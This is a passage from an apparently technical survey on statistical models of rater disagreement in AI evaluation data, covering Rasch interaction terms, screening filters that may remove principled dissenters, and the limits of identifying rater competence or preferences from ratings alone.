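When analysts already have a hypothesis about where raters differ, they can put it into the many-facet model. Differential rater functioning means that a rater, or a group of raters, is harsher on one kind of content than on another. The model represents it with an interaction term:

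$$\ln\frac{P(x_{nij}=k)}{P(x_{nij}=k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_i - \beta_{jg} - \tau_k$$

The new term *β*<sub>jg</sub> is the extra severity that rater *j* shows towards content of type *g*. It is negative when the rater is more lenient on that type than usual. Each rater's values average zero across the types, because *α*<sub>j</sub> already covers the rater's overall severity. The values for each type also average zero across raters, because otherwise a panel that is harsh on one type would be indistinguishable from poor content of that type.

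Suppose A and E score 20 answers that help with dangerous plans and 20 that refuse. A gives the helpful answers an average of 4 and the refusals an average of 2, and E does the reverse. In points instead of logits, the model estimates an average quality of 3 for both types and the same overall severity for both raters. E's interaction terms are +1 for the helpful answers and −1 for the refusals, while A's are −1 and +1.

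With one rater on each side, the terms show the disagreement without marking either rater as the outlier. But if more raters like A joined, E's terms would grow and A's would shrink, as with the residuals in the earlier example.

Averaging over 20 answers of each type reduces the noise in individual scores. If a rater's scores vary randomly by about one point, the average of 20 scores varies by only 0.22, so a one-point interaction is unlikely to be chance. With a single answer of each type, two scoring mistakes could produce the same numbers. The analyst also has to choose the right types, because E's interaction terms might all be close to zero if the 40 answers were sorted by length instead.

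*Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) looked for such interactions in an earlier round of the German exam described above. Twenty-nine raters scored essays by 1,359 candidates on three criteria: overall impression, treatment of the task and use of language. Of the 87 rater-criterion combinations, 37.9% departed strongly from the model's predictions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Only 3.6% of the rater-candidate combinations did.

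Each combination of rater and criterion had about 94 scores, but each combination of rater and candidate had only three. A test based on three scores will miss most real differences, so raters may have firm views about particular essays as well as about criteria.

The same raters passed the usual consistency checks. None had an infit or outfit above 1.3, the stricter of the two common limits, even though ratings deviated from the model's predictions in more than a third of the rater–criterion combinations. A team that looked only at misfit would have concluded that these raters differed in little besides severity.

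Eckes also tested for gender bias. The candidates' names were on the essays, so raters could have favored one gender. Women scored 0.44 logits higher than men overall, in line with earlier research on writing. Only one of the 58 combinations of a rater and a gender stood out. That rater was harsher on men than expected, but the result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

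The model uses the same kind of term for a rater who is harsh on men and one who is harsh on bad grammar. The first is plainly an error, because a candidate's gender has nothing to do with essay quality. Whether the second is an error depends on how much grammar ought to count, and the model contains no information about that.

Raters' own statements can help explain an interaction. In *Rater types in writing performance assessments* (2008), Eckes asked 64 raters from this exam how important they considered each of nine criteria, and found six types of rater with different priorities. *Operational rater types in writing assessment* (2012) compared the stated priorities of 18 of these raters with the scores they gave. Raters tended to be harsher on the criteria they considered important and more lenient on those they considered less important. Because the raters stated their priorities separately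 from the scoring, this is better evidence of a standard than a pattern in the scores alone. The exam board could still call the difference an error, since its rubric defines the criteria and sets their weights.

### From "bias" to "perspective"

Researchers have used the same kind of model on hate speech, where there is no exam board and people disagree about the standard itself. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, labelled by 11,143 raters recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanising or a call for violence. A many-facet Rasch model uses the answers to estimate one hate speech score per comment and one measure of strictness per rater. Higher scores mean more hateful content, so strict raters give higher scores here.

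The team has given the rater's number two names. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues call it "survey interpretation bias". In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022), Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues call it the rater's "perspective". In both papers, they adjust the comment's score to remove its influence.

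Along with the new name, the 2022 paper proposes giving the number to an AI model as an extra input, so that the model can predict how a stricter or more tolerant rater would label a comment. This keeps the rater's view available instead of only subtracting it.

However, a single number can only represent a perspective that is equally strict about everything. The project also removes raters whose answers fit the model badly. A rater who is twice as strict as everyone else can fit well, so their strictness still counts as a "perspective". But a rater who is strict about insults to religion and relaxed about insults to politicians fits less well and may look like a low-quality rater.

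Sachdeva and colleagues examined one such pattern in a second paper, *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022). They asked whether raters respond differently to comments about their own racial group. One of their three methods adds an interaction between the rater's group and the group the comment targets. After allowing for how hateful each comment was overall, they found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own group. In an invented example, if other raters have a 50% chance of labeling a comment "hateful", an interaction of 0.3 logits raises the chance to 57% for raters from the targeted group.

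Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling this bias, and the interaction has at least three possible explanations. Raters may recognise coded insults against their own group that others miss, in which case they are more competent on those comments. They may understand the comment just as others do but consider the harm more serious, which is a difference in values. Or they may sometimes see hostility where there is none. Outside evidence of the kind Lance and colleagues used could help test the first and third explanations, for instance by showing whether the phrases that only these raters flagged are known slurs. It would not settle a disagreement about how much harm is acceptable.

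The same caution applies to the nine AI raters that *Rating the Raters* (August 2026) placed on a scale built from this corpus. Two AI raters could be equally strict overall and still treat particular targets very differently, with one rating comments about religion most harshly and the other rating comments about gender most harshly. Detecting that difference would require estimating an interaction between rater and target.

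### Responding to the degree of harm

Raters can also differ in how their scores change as content becomes more harmful. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) studies this with public data in which people from different demographic groups scored AI-generated content for safety. It proposes measures of how consistently raters' scores respond to the degree of harm, and compares the results across age, gender and ethnic groups and across types of violation. The measures are non-parametric, so they assume no particular formula linking harm to scores.

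A made-up example shows why an average is not enough. Four raters score the safety of four outputs from 1 to 5, where 5 is completely safe.

| Rater | No harm | Slight harm | Moderate harm | Serious harm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |
| U | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

Rater S's scores differ from rater R's by a constant, which a severity correction removes. Rater U has the same average score as R, but U's scores don't fall as harm increases, so U may be careless.

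T has the highest average and would look lenient, yet T scores the seriously harmful output lower than R does. T's scores would make sense for someone who thinks adults can deal with moderate harm but a system should never cause serious harm. Lowering all of T's scores by half a point to match R's average would move T further from R on the seriously harmful output, where T is already harsher.

Measuring responsiveness requires first ranking the outputs by how harmful they are. If the ranking comes from the majority, a group that considers different things harmful will seem unresponsive. A rater who considers blasphemy very harmful and nudity only slightly harmful could look like U on a scale that ranks them the other way round, even if they judged every output carefully.

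### When constant strictness is a principle

The value differences so far have mostly been interactions. E objects to helping with dangerous plans, the essay readers favoured different qualities, and T draws a line at serious harm. This is expected, because people with different values usually disagree more about some things than others. A constant difference looks more like a habit in using the scale, and rater B's may be only that.

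But a constant can also follow from a principle. Suppose two moderators read every comment in the same way and always agree on the probability that it is hateful. One thinks that missing a hateful comment is as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, and so flags anything with a probability above 50%. The other thinks that a miss is three times as bad. For that person, flagging is the better choice whenever the probability is above

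$$\frac{1}{1+3} = 25\%$$

In log-odds, the two thresholds are 0 and −1.1. The gap of 1.1 is the same for every comment, whatever its subject, so it would appear in a rater model as a difference in strictness, with no interaction. The second moderator is careful, understands the scale, and could explain and defend the policy. The nine AI raters that flagged hate speech more readily than the median person may be following a similar policy if their developers wanted them to err on the side of caution. A high strictness score cannot show whether anyone intended this.

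Correcting for this difference would not change how the comments rank, but it could change which ones are removed. Setting the two moderators' average strictness to zero puts the threshold halfway between theirs in log-odds, at a probability of about 37%, so the corrected labels would follow a policy that neither moderator chose.

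## What happens to dissenters when unusual raters are removed?

Correcting a strict moderator's scores keeps them in the data, while removing the moderator deletes all of them, including the judgements nobody disputes. Teams often exclude raters, either by rejecting applicants after a test or by dropping raters once the scores are in. Most of the checks compare a rater's answers with someone else's, so a principled dissenter can fail them as easily as a careless rater.

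### How teams screen their raters

OpenAI at first left much of the screening of raters to a data vendor, Scale. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale collected items on which several trusted raters agreed, hid them among the real work and tracked how each freelancer did on them. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI required a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with its researchers, and later fired the lowest performers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where the requests included sensitive subjects, OpenAI chose raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on which text was sensitive and how to rank answers, with soft cut-offs of 75%. It also asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, so that the team would cover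 a broad range.

OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that agreement measures quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Leaving out the raters who agreed least did not improve the reward model.

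In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic recruited prolific raters but "did not filter workers based on agreement" (quoted in Chalkidis 2025, *Decoding Alignment*). Chalkidis surveyed the published documents of six model families and found that nearly all the detail about selecting raters dates from 2022 and 2023. Newer documents contain little or no such detail, so outsiders mostly don't know how the leading laboratories screen raters today.

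Wang and colleagues removed under-performing raters and outlying ratings from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset. For *HPSv3* (2025), a public dataset of preferences between images, applicants had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who guessed would pass about 0.6% of the time. But the artists' own "convergence rate" was only 80%. If that means a typical artist matched the final answers on 80% of pairs, that artist would fail the test 37% of the time.

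*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) presents a dataset about how long everyday events last. The team scored raters' competence with MACE, which treats every departure from its inferred answer key as spam. They removed the rater with the lowest score, recalculated agreement and repeated the process. The final agreement was 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees.

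That may be reasonable for questions about durations. But in the earlier example of raters L, M, N, P and Q, the same procedure would remove P and then Q, the two who put the user's safety first, raising alpha from 0.42 to 0.52 and then to 1. Ivey warns that a team using a standard competence model may think it has poor raters when it has good ones who systematically disagree.

Readers often can't tell from a paper whether removing unusual raters also removed dissenters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 rating tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers usually reported how they recruited raters, but often left out agreement figures and how they settled disagreements.

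### A cut-off of 0.5

If rater A from the five-rater example were the developer's researcher, a cut-off of 0.5 on weighted kappa with A would remove E along with C and D, leaving only B. If E were the researcher instead, the same cut-off on kappa with E would remove all four other raters, including A (0.45) and B (0.32).

The table shows how the first of these filters changes the average scores. The error is the average distance from the combined scores of A, B and E, the three raters who read the answers.

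| Raters kept | Average for answer 5 | Average for answer 6 | Error on answers 1–4 | Error on answers 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A, B and E | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The filter lowers the error over all six answers from 0.44 to 0.33 but doubles it on the two contested answers. A team that looked only at the total would think the filter had worked.

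A team could instead rank the raters by their average weighted kappa with the other four. C comes last at −0.08, followed by D at 0, E at 0.17, B at 0.23 and A at 0.26. Removing the lowest two raters would remove both careless raters and nobody else, but removing the lowest three would also remove E. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 on this average would remove everybody.

### Filters tested on raters already marked as careless

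Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked for the same pattern in real data. They needed datasets in which the careless raters, usually called spammers in this literature, were already identified and their answers kept.

One was DICES-350, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study differing views of safety (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Each of 123 raters in the United States judged the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot, and the team marked 19 raters as unreliable. The other was a survey by Huang, Fleisig and Klein (*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 2023), which asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about their experience of working there. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of its questions, all on a seven-point scale, and the answers of 207 people,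 40 of whom were marked as spammers. Most of these questions ask for opinions, so they have no correct answers.

One study compared four ways of ranking raters: MACE's competence score, average kappa with the other raters, the CrowdTruth method, and random numbers as a baseline. For each ranking, the researchers removed more and more raters, starting with the lowest-ranked.

CrowdTruth gives rater *i* a quality score *Q*<sub>i</sub>, which is the product of two weighted averages:

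$$Q_i = \frac{\sum_u c_u\, s(i,u)}{\sum_u c_u} \times \frac{\sum_{j,u} Q_j\, c_u\, s(i,j,u)}{\sum_{j,u} Q_j\, c_u}$$

The clarity *c*<sub>u</sub> measures how much raters agree on item *u*. The term *s*(*i*, *u*) is the similarity between rater *i*'s answer and everyone else's answers combined, and *s*(*i*, *j*, *u*) is the similarity between the answers of raters *i* and *j*. The scores depend on one another, so the method recalculates them until they stop changing. If seven other raters call a conversation safe and three call it unsafe, *s*(*i*, *u*) is 0.92 for a rater who says "safe" and 0.39 for one who says "unsafe". If the others split five to five, it is 0.71 for either answer.

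Disagreement therefore lowers a rater's score less on items that divide everyone. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) states that the purpose is "not to penalize disagreement with the majority" but to find raters who constantly disagree, including those who always pick the same answer. But both of a dissenter's averages still fall whenever the majority is large, and the dissenter then has less weight in everyone else's score.

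### Removing a few raters, or many

Fleisig and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of raters that a filter classified correctly. A team that keeps every rater classifies 104 of the 123 DICES raters (85%) and 167 of the 207 survey raters (81%) correctly. A filter beats this only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers.

On DICES, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best when they removed the lowest-scoring 2 to 4%. CrowdTruth and random removal soon did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, no filter beat removing nobody at any setting, which means that at least half of the people removed at every cut-off were genuine raters.

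Even in the best result, only 4% of the 123 raters, or about five people, were removed, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers stayed in the data.

Fleisig and colleagues also compared each question's average answer after filtering with the average among the genuine raters. On the survey, the gap changed little until the filters had removed about 5% of raters, then grew. On DICES, CrowdTruth widened the gap much faster than the other methods did. All three filters also reduced the variation in answers to each question, CrowdTruth most of all, but random removal did not.

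Less variety is weak evidence by itself, because removing people who answer at random would also reduce variety. The growing distance from the genuine raters' average is harder to explain unless the filters were removing genuine raters with unusual opinions. A third measure, which compares whole distributions of answers instead of averages, gave a less clear result. On the survey, it stayed fairly steady at first and eventually worsened, but on DICES it fluctuated.

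Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters, but the right figure must depend on the pool. Spammers made up 15% of the DICES raters and 19% of the survey's. If a vendor has already removed most of the careless raters, the lowest 4% of those who remain could be mostly dissenters.

### Raters who always give the commonest answer

Most of the spammers had filter scores similar to those of genuine raters, and their answers were about as varied. The spammers who stood out, mainly in DICES, gave answers that varied unusually little. They were like D, whereas agreement filters are better at catching raters like C.

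Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this with simulated spammers. When the spammers answered at random, all three filters clearly beat removing nobody, and accuracy peaked when the number of raters removed equalled the number of spammers. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth never beat removing nobody. MACE identified all of these spammers on DICES but failed on the survey.

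Agreement with other raters is a poor test of whether someone is rating carefully. Suppose 80% of raters call each conversation safe in one half of a dataset, and 40% do in the other half. A person who clicks "safe" every time without reading will match another rater 60% of the time on average. Two randomly chosen raters who do read the conversations will match 68% of the time on the first half and 52% on the second, which also averages 60%. A careful rater who sides with the minority slightly more often than average will therefore rank below the person who read nothing.

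This explanation fits CrowdTruth better than kappa, which corrects for how common each answer is. A fixed rater's kappa with anyone who varies their answers is 0, as D's was with A. But when two fixed raters give the same answer, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. If the software treats that as perfect agreement, 19 identical fixed raters among 123 would each have an average kappa of 18/122, or 0.15. A careful rater might score lower than that on a very subjective task.

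MACE failed on the survey for another reason. The same answer was the most common one on most questions, so MACE's inferred answer key consisted largely of that answer, and raters who always gave it looked perfectly competent.

When a filter keeps fixed raters and drops dissenters, both mistakes push the data towards the majority's answers.

### Who decided that these raters were careless?

In both datasets, quality checks determined which raters were marked as careless, and nobody knows for certain which raters actually were. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, so the finding that detectable spammers give fixed answers is partly built into the data. These checks could also have flagged a person who sincerely found nothing unsafe in any of the 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating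 sincere disagreement from noise needs more work.

Speed is an imperfect sign too. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 22.4% of respondents said a client had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast, and 41.5% said they did other things until a task's minimum time had passed. The survey's spam labels came from reading free-text answers, which is a more independent check than timing or repeated labels but depends on the reader's judgement.

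Removing raters can also change the demographic mix of those who remain. The DICES checks removed 14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women. They removed none of the 22 Latine raters, compared with 19 of the other 101. Because the groups are small and there are several comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance.

Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only these two. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref do not identify careless raters. The Measuring Hate Speech team removed raters for misfit, among other reasons, but the removed raters' data were not available, so that corpus could not be used either. It is therefore still unknown whether misfit cut-offs treat dissenters any better than the tested filters do. All the tested filters use only the answers themselves, and Fleisig and colleagues expect that adding timing records or questions with known answers would help.

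Screening raters by their agreement with experts would not have been safer. In DICES-350, the expert label and the raters' majority vote differed on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the expert saw a danger that the majority did not. A rater who always sided with the majority would have matched the experts on only 66% of conversations, below the 75% agreement that OpenAI looked for in 2022. The experts may have been right, since they wrote the safety guidelines, but a developer who screened this way would have been selecting raters who shared the experts' standard.

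### Raters who stay

Screening may change the answers of raters it doesn't remove. Clients on Mechanical Turk often accept only raters with a very high approval rate, and Huang and colleagues found that raters worry about rejected work because it can bar them from future tasks. If a client rejects answers for disagreeing with the majority, dissenters have a good reason to guess the majority's answer instead of giving their own, and their dissent would then disappear from the data even if no one was removed.

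Raters with relevant experience are especially at risk of removal, because general platforms have few of them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites research on gang-related tweets in which people from the communities concerned drew on their own lives and judged the tweets differently from graduate students. A majority vote would overrule such people, and an agreement filter might remove them.

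Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead kept the dissenters and trained a model to predict each rater's labels separately, for hate speech and for six emotions. On these seven tasks, the majority vote of the model's predictions matched the raters' majority label at least as well as the predictions of a model trained only on majority labels.

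## Which differences can ratings alone never reveal?

A model that predicts each rater's labels separately preserves both dissenters' judgements and careless raters' habits, so someone still has to decide which differences to respect. More ratings help with only part of that decision, because some competing explanations of a disagreement assign the same probability to every possible set of ratings.

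### A settled view or a passing one

We can split any score into four parts:

$$x_{nj} = q_n + a_j + g_{nj} + e_{nj}$$

Here *q*<sub>n</sub> is the quality of output *n*, and *a*<sub>j</sub> is a constant for rater *j* that is negative if the rater is severe. The pattern *g*<sub>nj</sub> is the amount by which this rater consistently scores this output higher or lower than quality and severity predict. The noise *e*<sub>nj</sub> changes each time the rater scores the output. Rater E's preference for answer 6 is part of the pattern, and the randomness in rater C's scores is part of the noise.

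If each rater scores each output once, the data contain only the sum of pattern and noise. For raters A and E, the variance that neither quality nor severity explained was 0.80. If pattern and noise are both normally distributed and vary independently from one score to the next, any given set of scores has the same probability whether that 0.80 is all pattern, half pattern and half noise, or all noise. E would give answer 5 a 2 again next month if it were all pattern, but could easily give it a 4 if it were all noise. New raters don't help, because each brings a new set of unknown patterns.

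Second scores from the same raters help separate noise from the pattern. When E scores answer 5 twice, the quality, the constant and the pattern are the same both times, so the two scores differ only by noise. The variance of such differences is twice the noise variance. If it is 0.40, the noise variance is 0.20 and the pattern accounts for the other 0.60.

Analysts who have only one score per rater and answer can instead restrict the pattern of rater differences that answer quality and the raters' constants don't explain. With 100 raters and 1,000 answers, there are 100,000 scores. Estimating quality and the constants uses up 1,099 of them, and estimating an unrestricted pattern uses up the other 98,901, leaving none to estimate the noise. If the pattern comes only from how far each rater puts the user's safety before the user's freedom, each entry in it is the product of two numbers, one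 for how protective the answer is and one for how much the rater likes protectiveness. Estimating this pattern uses up only 1,097 scores. If the analyst already knows which answers are protective and sorts them into two types, it uses up only 99.

Models of pairwise choices use similar restrictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that a single reliability number per rater cannot show that the same person may judge some kinds of request well and others badly. It describes models that relate a rater's behaviour to background information about the rater, using a table of coefficients with only a few underlying dimensions.

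Scores can reveal an unforeseen dimension only if several raters share it, as essay readers in the same school of thought did. If only one rater uses a dimension, scores can't distinguish it from that rater's noise, because a dimension fitted to one rater could match the noise exactly.

### How often raters disagree with themselves

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what is gained by asking raters the same question again when they must choose one of two answers, coded as +1 and −1. For each rater, *m* is the average of the choices they would make if asked the same question many times. Across all raters, *m* has mean *μ* and variance *τ*. They call *τ* persistent disagreement.

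One choice from each anonymous rater reveals only *μ*. If 70% choose the first of two answers, *μ* is 0.4, but *τ* can be anything from 0 to 0.84. If *τ* is 0, every rater would choose the first answer 70% of the time, while if it is 0.84, 70% of raters would always choose the first answer and the rest would always choose the second. A developer might reasonably average away the disagreement in the first case and respect it in the second, but no analysis of these choices can show which case applies.

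Repeated choices from the same raters settle the matter:

$$\tau = 2\,(d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}})$$

The first term in brackets is how often two different raters disagree, and the second is how often a rater's second choice differs from their first. With a 70–30 split, two raters disagree 42% of the time. If raters reverse their own choice 12% of the time, *τ* is 2 × (0.42 − 0.12) = 0.60. With 64 repeated pairs on a single comparison, the standard error of this estimate is roughly 0.1, so a team would usually have to pool many comparisons.

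Repeated ratings also can't reveal which raters have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer, since their choices look like noise. Saravanan and colleagues show that adding a "no preference" option makes it possible to identify the share of such responses.

Saravanan and colleagues warn that persistent disagreement may come from lasting differences in values, or from raters who apply different rubrics or understand the task differently. Rater D, who gave every answer a 4, would do so again and look perfectly consistent. A person who always clicks the answer on the left will also look consistent if the order stays the same. The formula also assumes that raters judge afresh the second time, so someone who recognises the question and copies their earlier choice will seem to have a firmer view than they do.

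### Three raters who share one truth

Some facts about raters are easy to recover from their ratings. Suppose every output has a true label, "good" or "poor", and rater *j* knows it with probability *c*<sub>j</sub> and otherwise tosses a coin. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) used this idea to estimate both an informant's knowledge of a culture and the answers to the questions when the researcher knows neither, and anthropologists have used it since.

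Two raters always match when both know the label. Otherwise at least one of them is tossing a coin, and a coin toss matches any label half the time. If the raters guess independently, their match rate *m*<sub>ij</sub> is

$$m_{ij} = c_i c_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c_i c_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2m_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j$$

Say that raters V and W match on 74% of outputs, V and X on 70%, and W and X on 65%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives products of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the two products that involve V and dividing by the third leaves V's competence squared:

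$$c_V^2 = \frac{c_V c_W \times c_V c_X}{c_W c_X} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30} = 0.64$$

V's competence is therefore 0.8, which makes W's 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and X's 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. Counting lucky guesses, the three are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time. This method needs accurate match rates but no correct labels. With only 100 shared outputs, each product has a standard error of about 0.1.

Two raters are not enough to identify each rater's competence, because a product of 0.48 fits competences of 0.8 and 0.6 as well as 0.96 and 0.5. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that the competences can be identified if at least three raters are not guessing at random and the average competence is positive.

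Dawid and Skene's model lets a rater be better at recognising good outputs than poor ones. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows that two-label data still identify all the model's parameters in that case, including the share of good outputs, if the analyst also uses how three raters' labels vary together. With more than two labels, agreement between pairs of raters is generally not enough to recover every entry of the confusion matrices. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to show that three conditionally independent measurements are usually enough, although they leave the names of the categories undetermined.

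These results don't automatically extend to richer models. Researchers have added terms for item difficulty and rater ability, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) says it is unclear whether those models are identifiable.

### Which way up is the answer key?

The three products also fit competences of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5. A negative competence means that a rater is wrong more than half the time. V would then be right only 10% of the time, W 20% and X 25%, and the true label of every output would be the reverse of what it was before. Match rates can't rule this out, because they stay the same when the true labels and the signs of all three competences are reversed together.

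Analysts rule it out by assumption. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of raters do better than chance, and Bonald and Combes assume that average competence is positive. Either assumption is usually safe for a whole dataset of easy questions.

Using ratings to judge which raters are right becomes less safe when a panel contains opposed groups. One of the hardest cases that Bonald and Combes construct has two raters who are often right, two who are equally often wrong, and many others who barely beat chance. The data clearly show that the two pairs oppose each other, but deciding which pair is right depends on the weak raters. By Bonald and Combes's formula, halving the panel's total competence quadruples the number of outputs needed to decide.

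On the four answers about dangerous plans, raters L, M and N always disagree with P and Q, so the products are 1 within each group and −1 between the groups. Either L, M and N are always right and P and Q always wrong, or the reverse. If we assume that most raters beat chance, we have to choose L, M and N because they outnumber P and Q three to two, which amounts to a majority vote on the disputed answers.

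### When raters share their mistakes

Like Dawid and Skene's model, the three-rater formula assumes conditional independence, which means that raters' errors are unrelated once the true label is known. AI raters violate this assumption badly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes this to shared training data, model families and later training. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI raters were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the raters saw a contradiction where there was none.

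The average correlation between two raters' errors was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent raters that would be worth as much as the panel:

$$\frac{9}{1 + (9 - 1) \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Shared mistakes make raters look more competent than they are. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 68% of outputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, any two agree on about 80.5%, and the three-rater formula gives each rater an accuracy of 89%.

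With three raters, the match rates could not reveal this, because three competences can reproduce three products exactly. A fourth rater makes a check possible. If one truth and independent errors explain the data, the L–M product times the P–Q product should equal the L–P product times the M–Q product, since both equal the product of all four competences. Over all eight answers, the first is 1 × 1 = 1 and the second is 0 × 0 = 0.

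Ratings can reveal that P and Q agree with each other more than a single key with independent errors allows, but not whether a shared value or a shared mistake produced that agreement. Some models account for it by allowing more than one consensus truth. But the nine AI raters would show the same kind of unexplained agreement if a few raters with different habits joined them, and nobody would say that the nine held a minority view about contradictions.

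### Mistaken, or judging by another truth?

P called answers 5 and 6 poor, although L, M and N called them good. On one explanation, there is a single truth, which L, M and N usually report, and P errs on exactly the disputed answers. On the other, P has a different truth for those answers and reports it as reliably as L reports L's. Suppose that everybody slips 10% of the time on the undisputed answers:

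| Explanation | The truth P should report for answer 5 | Chance that P reports it | Chance that P says "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P errs on the disputed answers | good | 10% | 90% |
| P has a different truth | poor | 90% | 90% |

Only the last column can be observed. The two explanations are the same for answers 1 to 4, and they give the same probability to each label on the other four. If slips are independent, P's eight labels have a probability of 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%, under both. If P repeats all eight labels a month later, the probability of the full record is 19% under both. With more raters, answers or repeats, the two explanations would still fit the labels equally well. So would a third, in which P is right and L, M and N err on the disputed answers.

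Dawid and Skene's model avoids the tie by ruling out the first explanation. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the model as assuming that a rater's response depends on an item only through its true label. So if answers 1 and 5 are both good, P must have the same chance of recognising each. The model can't give P 90% on one and 10% on the other, so it averages them and estimates that P is right only half the time, as in the worked example.

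Assuming that error never makes a rater worse than chance would break the tie in the other direction. Carelessness or ignorance should pull a rater towards 50%, and P is at 10% on the disputed answers, so P's labels would have to express a different truth. But a misconception can make a careful rater much worse than chance. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds will mark accurate answers about colds as poor and inaccurate ones as good, will do so again next month, and will agree with others who share the belief. These ratings have the same form as P's. We call this rater mistaken and P a dissenter because we know, from outside the ratings, that medicine has settled the question about colds and that no experiment could settle how much risk a climber should be free to take.

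Researchers who train image classifiers on unreliable labels call this problem instance-dependent noise, meaning that error rates vary with the content. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), the usual assumption is that error rates depend only on the true label. Methods that drop this assumption need a substitute, such as a cap on the error rate, a rule that errors depend on parts of the item, or extra information about the errors.

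*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits each item into a part that determines the true label and a part that leads to mistakes, and proves that the error rates are identified if the second part can be recovered. The two parts are fairly easy to tell apart in a blurred photograph of a dog. For answer 5, the analyst would have to decide whether helping with a dangerous plan affects how good the answer is or only misleads raters like P, and the raters disagree about that same question.

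*InstanT* (2023) restates a theorem that three informative labels per item are enough to identify error rates that vary from item to item, provided the labels are independent and equally reliable. The theorem doesn't determine which inferred label corresponds to which true label. If error rates can vary freely with content, the analyst has to decide this separately for each kind of content. For disputed answers, this means deciding again whether the majority is right.

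### Can we infer what people want from what they do?

Ratings are a kind of behaviour, so a more general result about behaviour applies to them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and limitations. Applying *p* to *R* gives the person's policy, *π* = *p*(*R*), which is what they do in every situation.

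Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem states that for every policy *π* and every reward *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces *π*. So anything a person does is compatible with any values. More observation can't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that statements about what is don't imply any about what ought to be.

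Their poker example shows that opposite values can lead to the same action even without a bizarre planner. Alice holds a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she must call or fold, which ends the game. She calls if she wants the money and expects to win because of her cards. She also calls if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and expects to lose because he seems confident. Raters can differ in this way too. E may mark down answer 5 because E objects to helping the climber, or because E values the climber's freedom but wrongly believes that the answer leaves out a serious risk.

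### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

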